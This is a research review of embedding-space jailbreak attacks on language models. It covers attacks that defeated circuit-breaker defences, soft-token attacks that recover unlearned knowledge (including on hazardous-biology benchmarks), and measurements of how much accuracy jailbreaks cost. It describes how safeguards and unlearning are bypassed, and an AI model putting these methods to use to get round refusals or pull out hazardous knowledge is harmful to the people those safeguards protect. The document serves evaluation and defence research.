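In the original tests, the defence cut the success rate of an embedding-space attack from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than 1%. In one example, the model's internal vectors began to diverge while it was still processing an affirmative opening that the researchers had written. A circuit breaker can therefore take effect before the model generates any words of its own, so an attack that produces its exact target opening may still get nonsense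 after it.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) then showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a better-tuned attack could get past the defence. With one answer per request, it succeeded on 57.2% of requests for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama 3. When they generated 20 answers at different stages of the attack and counted a request as broken if any was harmful, both figures rose to 100%. Before they changed the starting point of the soft tokens, the models had produced the target correctly and then looped.

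The attack in the later paper by Schwinn and colleagues was ten times longer and again reached 100% on the hardened models, but the extra steps may not have been necessary. Schwinn and Geisler had taken an answer every five steps, so their 20 answers covered only about 100 steps. In their tests, the final increase to 100% came from counting the best of 20 answers, not from a longer attack.

Neither paper measured the quality of the output text. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random outputs from each model to check the automatic judge, and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful. They also read 20 outputs that the judge had marked as harmless and disagreed with three. This was a reasonable check that the judge wasn't inflating the success rate, but they did not check whether the outputs were accurate. Schwinn and colleagues compared perplexity and toxicity with and without the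 attack only on Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, not on the hardened models.

The judge would probably have rejected pure gibberish, so the hardened models must have written some readable harmful text. That text could still be worse than what the original models would have written. The defence scrambles the internal state that the model uses to write about these subjects, and an attack might restore enough of it for fluent sentences but not for correct details. To find out, researchers would need to ask the original and hardened models the same questions under attack and check their answers against an answer key.

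### What a strength-against-quality curve should plot

A useful experiment would vary one kind of strength, starting from zero (the unattacked model), and hold the others fixed. At each strength, it would collect the same number of answers to every request and report what share were refusals, unreadable, off topic, on topic but wrong, or correct and complete. Beyer and colleagues' method of saving every step and drawing many answers from it would work well here, though they scored harm and not correctness. The answers would also have to be long enough for problems to appear after the opening. When Yuan and colleagues ran the soft-token attack on Llama 2 until the target appeared and then graded up to 200 tokens of text, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 74%.

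The curve should continue well past its peak. Researchers often report the result at the number of steps that works best. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* does this with 4,000 steps on one of its models, although it also prints the results for other step counts. Cumulative ASR is even more selective, because the best point can differ for each request. In the clipped-inputs study, attacks using inputs of 100 vectors would have a cumulative score of at least 72% over the three checkpoints, even though only 18% were still working at the end. An attack that gave a good answer at 19 of 20 checkpoints would get the same cumulative score as one that gave a good answer once and nonsense the other 19 times.

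Picking the best point also inflates the success rate by giving the grader more chances to pass a bad answer. If a grader wrongly passed 5% of worthless answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass at least one of 20 worthless answers 64% of the time, so an attack that never produced a usable answer could have a cumulative ASR of 64%.

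## Are the facts right when the correct answer is known?

Embedding-space attacks on unlearned models recover some correct facts that the models had stopped giving, although the published scores overstate how reliably they do so. Unlearned models suit this question because researchers know what the model is supposed to have forgotten and can write questions with an answer key. They can also put the same questions to the model as it was before unlearning, which shows roughly how much there was to recover. A typical HarmBench request has no answer key, and few graders would recognise a correct answer to it.

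An unlearned model is an imperfect substitute for one that refuses. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline, whereas unlearning interferes with its access to the knowledge, so an attack has more to undo. A model trained only to refuse might therefore answer more accurately under the same attack.

### The Harry Potter test

Schwinn and colleagues' main test of accuracy used the Llama 2 model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. This model makes up answers to questions about the books rather than refusing them. For example, it names Harry's best friends as Sarah and Tom, and calls Hagrid's giant spider Sprinkles.

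Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write 55 short-answer questions, such as one asking for the name of the village near Hogwarts. For each question, GPT-4 also wrote an affirmative target response that didn't give the answer away, and the researchers reviewed the whole set by hand. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right keyword.

The original Llama 2 answered 19 of the 55 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered two (3.6%). The table shows the unlearned model's scores under attack, with the number of questions in brackets.

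| Attack | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 25.5% (14) | 21.8% (12) | 20.0% (11) |
| Universal | 30.9% (17) | 30.9% (17) | 25.5% (14) |

The best attacks scored within two correct answers of the original model. Two older methods, which look for traces of the answer in the model's middle layers and use no soft tokens, scored only 7.2% and 9.0%.

The universal attack also worked on questions that weren't used to fit it. With one soft token fitted to a quarter of the questions, it recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest (12 of 42). With half the questions used for fitting, it recovered 17.9%, but that is five of only 28 questions. These results are stronger evidence than the ones in the table because the vectors weren't fitted to the test questions. Whether soft tokens can themselves encode an answer is a separate problem.

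Some of the recovered answers are clear and correct, as when the attacked model named Sirius Black as Harry's godfather. Others are muddled. In one, the model gave the three-headed dog's name as an emoji, then gave two more emojis for its name in later books before finally answering Fluffy. The keyword check passes both answers. It also passes one that correctly names the village of Hogsmeade but places it beside an enchanted forest of the same name, which isn't in the books. The score therefore shows that each passing answer contains one correct fact, but not whether the rest is true.

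### Many tries against one

The comparison between 30.9% and 34.5% is uneven because the original model had one try at each question, while the attacked model's score is a cumulative ASR, which counts many tries. The paper's main text gives 20 checks per question, but its appendix gives 100, one for every optimisation step.

The researchers also got extra tries from what the paper calls a multi-layer attack, which converts the internal state at every layer of the network into text. Normally only the last layer produces text. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so 100 checks would yield 3,200 pieces of text per question, or 1,600 without the first 16 layers, which never contributed a correct answer. The scores in the table probably include all the layers, since the paper reports that multi-layer attacks did better in every Harry Potter experiment. On the 42 unseen questions, using only the last layer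 lowered the score from 28.6% to 23.8%.

The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate if they are independent. With a chance p of being right on each try, the chance of being right at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. With 20 guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%. A multiple-choice test that counted a question as correct if any of 20 guesses was right would therefore give this model a nearly perfect score.

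Repeated guessing could also inflate the results in *REBEL* (2026), which describes an attack that evolves prompts over repeated rounds to recover hidden knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, unlearned models scored close to 25% under ordinary prompting, and the attack reached success rates of 85% to 93%. Random guessing would reach 87% in seven tries and 92% in nine, so those rates can't be interpreted without the number of tries per question.

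The Harry Potter questions had no options to choose from, so blind guessing would rarely work, but repeated tries make a correct guess more likely. A model that gave the right name 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of giving it at least once in 20 independent tries, and a 63% chance in 100. Checks of a single optimisation, however, are not independent.

It's debatable whether inflating the score this way is a flaw. A model that answers "Hogsmeade" even 1% of the time has not forgotten the name, given how many other names it could have produced. Schwinn and colleagues chose the cumulative score because they argue that an unlearned model shouldn't reveal sensitive information even after many attempts. One leak in 20 tries is a failure for a developer who has promised to delete something, even if one correct answer in 20 is little use to somebody who needs it.

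Another experiment in the same paper suggests that extra tries alone could account for most of the rise from 3.6% to 30.9%. The researchers took 100 random samples per question from the unlearned model, without soft tokens, and got the right answer at least once for 27.8% of the questions. Combining soft tokens with sampling raised the score to 38.2%, or 21 questions, which is higher than the original model's 34.5%. The attack was not fitted to any Harry Potter answers, so it is unlikely to have added knowledge that the original lacked. More likely, the original would also have scored higher with more tries.

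The combination got about six more questions right than sampling alone, so the soft tokens seem to help. But the paper doesn't report how many tries the combined score is based on, and six questions out of 55 is a small margin. The 95% confidence interval for 17 correct answers out of 55 is roughly 20% to 44%.

A fair comparison would give the original model the same attack, number of tries and choice of layers. Alternatively, researchers could fix the stopping point in advance and grade a single answer from the last layer, which is closer to how a person would use the attack. Schwinn and colleagues report neither test. Their results are good evidence that Harry Potter facts survived the unlearning, but much weaker evidence of how often the attacked model would answer correctly.

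### Invented authors and a real book

Schwinn and colleagues ran a second unlearning test with TOFU, a set of questions about made-up authors. Because the facts are invented, a model can't have learned them elsewhere, which makes the results easier to interpret. The researchers trained a 7B Llama 2 on the facts, then used two methods to make it forget 1% of them. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to the answers it should forget. Gradient difference does the same while continuing to train the model on the facts it should keep. The attack's target was "Sure, the answer is".

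The answers were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearned models scored 0.28 (gradient ascent) and 0.26 (gradient difference) without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with one. The number of soft tokens made little difference. On unseen questions, the universal attack scored up to 0.52 in the paper's tables, but the appendix text gives 0.41.

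ROUGE-1 was designed to judge summaries and is a poor test of factual accuracy. Suppose the reference answer is "Bake the bread at 220 degrees for 35 minutes". The answer "Bake the bread at 120 degrees for 35 minutes" shares eight of its nine words and scores 0.89, but the bread would not bake properly. "It takes 35 minutes in an oven at 220" is correct, but it shares only four of nine words and scores 0.44. A set of answers could therefore score about 0.5 whether most of them were right or wrong.

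Sentence structure could explain part of the gain on TOFU. Answers to questions about authors tend to have a similar structure, with a name, a verb and a few stock words. If unlearning had left the model writing nonsense, getting it to write a normal sentence about an author would raise the overlap even if it recovered no facts. The scores are also cumulative. The paper describes them as the minimum over a set of answers, but presumably means the maximum, since the measure is supposed to parallel cumulative ASR. It gives no score for the model before unlearning, so 0.5 could be half the original score or nearly all of it.

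The third experiment used an 8B Llama 3 that had not been trained to forget anything. Schwinn and colleagues split the first Harry Potter book into pairs of neighbouring sentences and fitted one set of soft tokens to 527 pairs to make the second sentence of each more likely to follow the first. They then gave the model the first sentence of each of 100 other pairs and told it to continue the paragraph from the book. The soft tokens raised the ROUGE-1 score from 0.11 to 0.22.

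The paper interprets this as the extraction of training data. That may be partly right, but the score was only 0.22, and exact recitation would score 1. The soft tokens were also fitted to hundreds of sentences by the same author about the same characters, so they could have encoded the usual sentence length, the habit of ending dialogue with "said", and how often "Harry" and "Hagrid" occur. These patterns would increase the overlap on unseen pairs even if the model had memorized none of them. Repeating the experiment on a similar novel published after the model's training would separate memorization from style, as would counting long runs of exactly matching words.

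### Hazardous biology with four options

Tests on hazardous subjects mostly use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has nearly 1,300 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make an 8B Llama 3 forget this material and then ran 11 attacks on the resulting models. Five attacks changed only the prompt's text, and six tampered with the model's internals. Two of those six are relevant here. One altered the embeddings of a fixed sentence that introduces the questions, following Schwinn and colleagues' attack but with a limit on the size of the change. The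 other altered the same sentence's activations at the fifth layer. The remaining four attacks changed the weights, one by deleting the least important 15% and three by fine-tuning.

Che and colleagues used only universal attacks. They fitted the embedding attack to 64 questions held out of the test, then applied the same change to every test question. They did this so that a higher score would reflect recovered ability rather than an attack that forces a particular answer to a particular question. This design also largely avoids the repeated-guess problem, because they couldn't keep adjusting the attack on each test question until the model answered correctly.

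The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best version of each unlearned model. RR is the circuit-breaking method, here used for unlearning.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
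| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The last column shows the best result from six attacks, so the embedding and activation attacks could have done no better. For example, neither can have gained more than 31 percentage points on RMU or more than eight on TAR. Their gains were probably well below these limits in most cases, because Che and colleagues single out fine-tuning as especially effective.

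One step of fine-tuning on 64 texts about non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text could hardly teach a model the answers to over a thousand specialised questions, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports the same pattern for another family of unlearned models. Attacks that changed the weights often restored accuracy almost to the original level, while a method that only read the activations failed to find the knowledge.

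Che and colleagues also compared the attacks across 65 unlearned models. The embedding and activation attacks tended to succeed on the same models as the text attacks, while the success of fine-tuning on biology varied across models in a different way. Altered embeddings may therefore work much like an unusually flexible prompt, recovering what a good prompt could but missing some of what fine-tuning recovers. If so, an embedding attack could produce a wrong answer even though the model has the right one stored.

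The first row of the table is the control that the Harry Potter test lacked. The original model had not been through unlearning, yet the best text attack raised its score by five points. The attack may have made the model better at taking the test, or the gain may come from reporting the best of several attacks. Several of the text attacks' gains on unlearned models are smaller than five points.

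### Scores that rise without the knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a more serious problem with multiple-choice scores. They trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on data with text about hazardous biology removed, so the models should have had little of that knowledge to recover. They then altered the models' activations at five depths, starting with layer 0, using changes fitted to 32 held-out questions. The attack was "surprisingly effective" at raising the multiple-choice score.

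The same kind of attack failed when the researchers removed the options from the prompt. In this "cloze" version, the prompt contains only the question, and the software scores each candidate answer by the probability the model assigns to it, adjusted for length. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. They had already tried to prevent this by dropping every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

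Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that scores 25% after unlearning does worse than this simple trick, so the unlearning must have disrupted its test-taking as well as its knowledge of biology. An attack that repaired only the test-taking could raise the score from 25% to 46% without recovering any of that knowledge.

The longest-option trick gives a rough way to sort Che and colleagues' results. The best text attacks on unlearned models scored between 27% and 39%, which is lower than the trick would score. The best tampering attacks scored 57% or more on seven of the eight methods, too high for the trick alone to explain. The embedding attack's own scores are somewhere below these best scores, so a gain from altered embeddings needs a cloze test or something similar before it counts as recovered knowledge.

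An attack can also raise the score by repairing a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a 7B model, Zephyr, whose accuracy on general questions fell to about chance level (26%) after gradient ascent. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 16.5 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55%. The paper concludes that the fine-tuning had partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restored the targeted knowledge. Two of Che and colleagues' methods, GradDiff and TAR, also left models less able to produce fluent text, so GradDiff's jump from 25% to 67% may include some general repair. Testing general knowledge under the same attack would show how much of the jump came from that repair.

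Even a real gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't mean that the model can write a correct answer. In one case in *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, removing a single direction from a model's activations raised its accuracy on WMDP, but the text it generated was unrelated to the input. Picking a letter from A to D takes only one token, and an attack can improve that choice while leaving the model unable to write a usable sentence.

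### Hazardous questions without options

The most informative experiment would put open-ended hazardous questions to a model under an embedding-space attack and have experts mark its written answers against a key. Such a study may exist, but the closest recent work uses fixed options. O'Brien and colleagues' cloze test hides the options from the model, but it still ranks expert-written answers instead of having the model write its own. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) turned hazardous material into questions with free-form answers and used them to train models to forget, but measured the result with multiple-choice questions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) ran three jailbreaks on unlearned models and counted a success whenever the correct letter was the most probable of the four.

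The questions are an imperfect measure of dangerous knowledge. When people rated a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, they judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. Success on one test also may not carry over to another. Che and colleagues tried their models on a separate biology evaluation from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Models that did well on WMDP-Bio tended to do well on it too (a correlation of 0.64). But once the researchers accounted for this relationship, the gains from embedding and activation attacks on WMDP-Bio did little to predict a model's result on the other test.

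An experiment graded by experts would need a few safeguards that existing experiments mostly lack. Researchers would fit the soft tokens to one set of questions, test them on another, and decide in advance which single output to grade. They would run the same attack on a version of the model that had never been trained to refuse or forget, as other researchers have done for text jailbreaks, to see whether the attack itself reduces accuracy. The experts would need to check the whole answer, not just a keyword.

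## Can the attack supply the answer itself?

An attack can supply the answer itself if the attacker optimises the soft tokens to produce the whole answer. A single soft token can make a model recite text it has never seen, so a correct answer produced this way is not evidence of what the model knows. Most embedding-space attacks on refusals aim only for an opening such as "Sure, here is". In those attacks the facts have to come from the model, except for the little information added when a grader picks the best of many attempts.

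### Reciting what a model never learned

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether these attacks can check that unlearning has worked. If it has, the forgotten text should be harder to force out of the unlearned model than out of the model before unlearning. They measured difficulty by the number of soft tokens needed. Unlike Schwinn and colleagues, they used the complete answer as the target response.

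They appended soft tokens to each question, starting from randomly chosen ordinary tokens, and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps. If the model still didn't produce the answer, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The questions came from TOFU, the set about invented authors. They ran every attack five times on the original model, a version trained on TOFU, and trained versions that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. The table shows the average number of soft tokens needed.

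| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so the original model can't have learned anything about TOFU's fictional authors. It still produced the answers with about as many soft tokens as the model trained on them. No two versions of the same model differed significantly (the lowest p-value was 0.509).

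A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the models were equally easy to attack, and the standard deviations here were about as large as the averages. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The number of soft tokens needed evidently depends on how long the optimiser runs, so it is a poor measure of what a model retains. But the main finding doesn't depend on that number, because the attack produced the right answers from a model that couldn't have learned them.

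The same experiment on Harry Potter is less informative. The attack needed an average of 4.1 to 6.5 soft tokens on the unlearned model, depending on the prompt format, and 5.6 on Llama 3. Llama 3 was almost certainly trained on text about Harry Potter, so the comparison doesn't include a model without that knowledge. With chat formatting, the researchers also recovered all the supposedly forgotten information from the unlearned model by rewording the questions by hand. That is better evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than any of the soft-token results, provided that the reworded questions didn't hint at the answers.

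### How much one soft token can hold

Chen and colleagues then tried text that no model could have learned in training. They drew characters at random from the 94 printable ASCII characters (letters, digits and punctuation) and optimised soft tokens to reproduce the string, with no request in the prompt. One soft token was enough to reproduce 150 characters, and ten could reproduce more than 400. The paper's introduction calls these characters "tokens", but the experiment used characters. The researchers tested five strings at each length and restarted failed runs from a new starting point, at most ten times per string. The 400 characters aren't a limit, because the researchers stopped at ten soft tokens only for lack of computing time.

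Counting the bits of information involved shows where these strings came from. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

one random character: log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits

150 random characters: 150 × 6.55 ≈ 983 bits

one ordinary token from a 32,000-word vocabulary: at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits

If a model always picks the most probable next token, a prompt of one ordinary token can lead to at most 32,000 different outputs. There are about 2⁹⁸³ possible strings of 150 characters, so specifying one takes about 983 bits, or at least 66 ordinary tokens. The weights can't have supplied the missing information, because the researchers drew the strings after the model had finished training, so nearly all of it must have come from the soft token.

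Five strings are enough to support that conclusion. A soft token that could reach only half of all possible strings would have about a 3% chance of succeeding on all five, and reaching even that half takes 982 bits.

A soft token has room to encode the target text because its numbers can take almost any values. In Llama 2 7B, a soft token's 4,096 numbers could hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, whereas an ordinary token must be one of the 32,000 in the vocabulary. The optimiser searches for values that make the model's fixed layers produce the target text.

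Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this room a model can use. They optimised one vector per text and calculated

information gain = H(without the vector) − H(with the vector)

where H is the total cross-entropy of the text in bits, or how much of the text the model can't predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens of text from old books, but only 792 tokens of random words. The information gain was similar in both cases, at 4,866 and 4,541 bits, or about 7% of the theoretical capacity. Book text goes further because the model can predict much of it unaided, and the vector has to supply only the rest. Fan fiction published too recently to be in the training data fitted just as well as the books, with a gain of 4,769 bits.

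These figures suggest why counting soft tokens couldn't distinguish between Chen and colleagues' models. The book text needed roughly three bits per token. At that rate, a 50-token answer would take about 150 bits if it were new to the model and almost none if the model had memorised it, and a single soft token can easily hold either amount.

Kuratov and colleagues treated a text as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding ones. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors tended to fall on the first or second token, so when the model wrote the text by itself, it went wrong at once and never recovered. They therefore required perfect reproduction, adding one token at a time until the optimiser failed, and still stored an average of 1,438 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

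They also tested whether a model could use a text stored this way. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible of four continuations of a passage. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% normally, but only 41% when a vector storing the passage came before the passage itself. On a version of the MMLU exam questions that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, whereas a random vector did little harm. The damage therefore came from what the optimiser had put into the vector, not merely from the vector being unlike any real token. A model under this kind of attack might recite a bread recipe perfectly but fail to say how long the loaf should bake.

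### What the target contains

Whether a forced answer comes from the model or the attacker depends on what the attacker put in the target. If the target is the full answer, a correct output may come entirely from the attacker, because the optimiser adjusts the soft tokens until they supply whatever the model lacks. Such an attack teaches the attacker little, since they need the answer to begin with. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the answer may be enough to get the rest. That would help the attacker, but only the text after the target would be evidence of what the model knows.

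If the target is only "Sure, here is", the soft tokens still have room for facts, but the loss doesn't measure whether they contain any. In the first section's worked example, the attack lowered the loss from 8.3 to 0.2, a change of about 12 bits. The loss would be the same whether the model went on to say that bread bakes at 220 °C or at 120 °C, so the optimisation does not favour the right temperature.

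A grader with an answer key can still add information by counting only the best of several attempts. Choosing one of n outputs adds at most log₂ n bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 outputs and 11.6 bits for 3,200, the most texts per question that the Harry Potter attack could have produced. A choice among 20 outputs can single out one name from about 20 candidates, so it could account for a one-word answer but not a long procedure. A recipe with ten independent choices, each with eight plausible values, would contain 30 bits, and random guessing would take about a billion attempts to get them all right.

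The table sorts the main results by what the attacker could have supplied.

| Result | Target of the optimisation | What could have come from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, all experiments | The full answer or string | All of it |
| Kuratov and colleagues; Tarasov and colleagues | The full text | Whatever the model couldn't predict |
| Schwinn and colleagues, HarmBench | An opening that repeats the request | The topic |
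| Schwinn and colleagues, Harry Potter and TOFU questions | An opening without the answer | A few bits, through the choice among attempts |
| Schwinn and colleagues, continuing a Harry Potter book | Other sentences from the same book | Style and common names |
| Che and colleagues, hazardous biology | Other questions from the same test | Test-taking habits |

The title of Chen and colleagues' paper is therefore broader than its evidence. Their experiments show that attacks targeting the full answer can't test unlearning, but didn't include an attack that targeted only an answer's opening. Schwinn and colleagues' target openings did not contain the answers, so Chen and colleagues' result doesn't explain the facts recovered from the unlearned Harry Potter model. The TOFU scores are less conclusive, because Schwinn and colleagues don't report the same attack on a model that had never seen the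 invented authors.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that a test should put as little new information into the model as possible, a rule it calls "minimal information injection". The paper applies this rule to both fine-tuning and attacks on the prompt, since either can teach a model what the test is supposed to find.

### Patterns picked up from other questions

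Several methods fit soft tokens to one set of complete answers and test them on another. For example, *CoSPED* (2025) describes work by Ozdayi and colleagues (2023), who trained soft prompts to make a model continue passages it had memorised. The soft tokens can't contain an answer that the optimiser never saw, but they can pick up patterns that make the answer easier to guess.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed how much such patterns can contribute. They tested BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, on 34,039 facts such as where a person was born. For each type of fact, they optimised a few input vectors on up to 1,000 examples, none of which appeared in the test. Accuracy rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6% with the optimised vectors.

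Much of that gain may not have come from BERT's knowledge. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same examples but with no language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It had learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Zhong and colleagues then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned. The optimised vectors still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the network always give the most common answer for that type of fact.

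To separate the two sources, they split the test into "easy" facts, which models without BERT's knowledge could get right from the examples, and "hard" facts, which those models got wrong. The optimised vectors scored 75.6% on the easy facts, compared with 41.5% for handwritten prompts, and 33.0% on the hard ones, compared with 24.3%. The vectors apparently helped BERT recall some facts, but the gain was about four times as large where guessing was possible. Even the gain on the hard facts may include some guesswork, since a better model without BERT's knowledge might have found patterns that these models missed.

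### OpenAI's wrong answers in maths

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini with soft tokens to make them give wrong answers. Both are OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. Each prompt contained a maths problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled only that passage and filled it with soft tokens.

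The problems were two-digit additions, two-digit multiplications and harder questions from the MATH benchmark. The attacker tried to make the model answer either 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers collected the model's own reasoning on a set of training problems. They then optimised the soft tokens to make the model more likely to produce that reasoning followed by the attacker's chosen answer, and tested the tokens on new problems.

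With no limit on the vectors' length, a few soft tokens brought the success rate close to 100%, but the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of an ordinary embedding. Zaremba and colleagues therefore also tried shrinking the vectors back to the average embedding length every few steps. They report detailed results for this version on multiplication with the "plus one" goal. The attack succeeded less often when the model had more time to reason, but enough soft tokens still worked well at every level of reasoning they tried. More reasoning time helped the model resist on nearly all the tasks. The model resisted least when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. They caution that the length limit makes the optimisation harder, so a better attack within the same limit may exist.

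The three goals differ in what the attacker supplies. The answer 42 is the same for every problem, so the soft tokens can supply all of it. For "plus one" they can supply only the rule. One of the paper's sample problems is 72 × 77, which is 5,544. To answer 5,545 on a problem the optimiser never saw, the model has to do the multiplication correctly and then add one. This attack's success is therefore good evidence that soft tokens can redirect a model without destroying a skill it needs for the answer. It also means a wrong answer under attack doesn't prove that the model couldn't have given the right one.

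This evidence may not apply to attacks on refusals. The targets included the model's own working, so the optimization favored soft tokens that left the arithmetic intact. Optimizing for "Sure, here is" does not favor such tokens. The models were also following an instruction to ignore a passage, not refusing a harmful request.

### Controls that separate the two sources

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. Any correct answers it gives must come from the attacker or from guesswork, so researchers can subtract its score from the main result. Chen and colleagues did this with TOFU. For hazardous subjects, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch would work. Using a model with random weights, as in the BERT experiment, takes less compute, but Zhong and colleagues warn that a random network is harder to optimise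 and may understate how much an attack can exploit.

Held-out questions stop the optimiser from copying the tested answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) applies the same principle to fine-tuning, using text that gives no direct information about the test questions. It focuses on questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned model answered badly. A question the original model couldn't answer can't be used to test whether fine-tuning recovered anything.

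A universal attack has less capacity for each answer, but using one doesn't rule out that the attack supplies the answers if its targets contain them. Storing 55 one-word answers at 15 bits each would take 825 bits, which is less than one soft token held in the random-string experiment. The attack might fail to store them in practice, because matching each question to its answer is harder than reciting a single string, but testing on held-out questions removes the doubt.

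When the target has to be a full answer, researchers can also test a false answer of the same length and style. For example, they might fit one set of soft tokens to "Bake the bread at 220 °C for 35 minutes" and another to the same sentence with 120 °C. If the model produces both equally easily, the true sentence is no evidence that the model had learned the correct temperature. Chen and colleagues' random strings are an extreme version of this control, but they don't resemble real answers, so they can't show how much easier it is to produce a true sentence than a false one.

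The comparison should use the loss after a fixed number of steps, since both versions will succeed with enough steps. It also needs several false versions, because a model may assign one number a lower probability than another for reasons unrelated to baking. Running the same pairs on a model that never trained on the material would show how large that effect is. The true answer must have a bigger advantage in the model under test than in this second model before there is reason to think that the model under test contributed the fact.

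## How much accuracy do other jailbreaks cost, and does that carry over?

Jailbreaks written in ordinary text remove anywhere from almost none to more than nine tenths of a model's accuracy. Researchers measure this loss on harmless questions because harmful requests rarely have an answer key. Neither of the two main studies tested an embedding-space attack. The most similar attack they tested, a text attack called GCG, seems to have reduced accuracy only a little. That is some reason to expect a small loss from embedding-space attacks, but there are also reasons to expect a large one.

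### Making a model refuse school maths

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the test in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They applied 37 jailbreaks to 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals of harmful requests tended to lower its score the most. But GPT-4o would have answered these questions without a jailbreak, so the test measured how the jailbreaks' wording affected accuracy when there was no refusal to overcome.

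In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They then applied jailbreaks and compared the answers with those the models gave before they were made to refuse. The questions were 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. The models were Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8B, 70B and 405B) and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

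The simplest way to produce refusals was a standing instruction not to answer maths questions, which made the 70B model refuse more than 99% of the GSM8K problems. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals produced refusal rates of about 95% in the two smaller Llama models. For Claude, the researchers relied on its existing safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the maths problems to mention bombs or drug dealing while keeping the numbers and answers the same, and Claude refused 92.8% of them.

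Rewriting a problem might itself make it harder, so the researchers also wrote a control version about unicorns, potions and other odd but harmless things. Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the ordinary GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn ones. The rewriting may have removed information from some problems, or the strange setting may have distracted the model. The researchers therefore kept a harmful version only if the model could solve the unicorn version of the same problem, and they used the unicorn problems as Claude's baseline.

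Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse maths didn't make it worse at other subjects. It scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before the fine-tuning and 84.6% afterwards.

### Calculating the jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when an attack bypasses its refusals:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

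Baseline accuracy is the original model's score before it learned to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the attacked model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a mistake. (In one place, the paper defines a successful jailbreak of a maths question as one that gives the correct answer. This must be a slip, because jailbroken accuracy would then always be 100%.)

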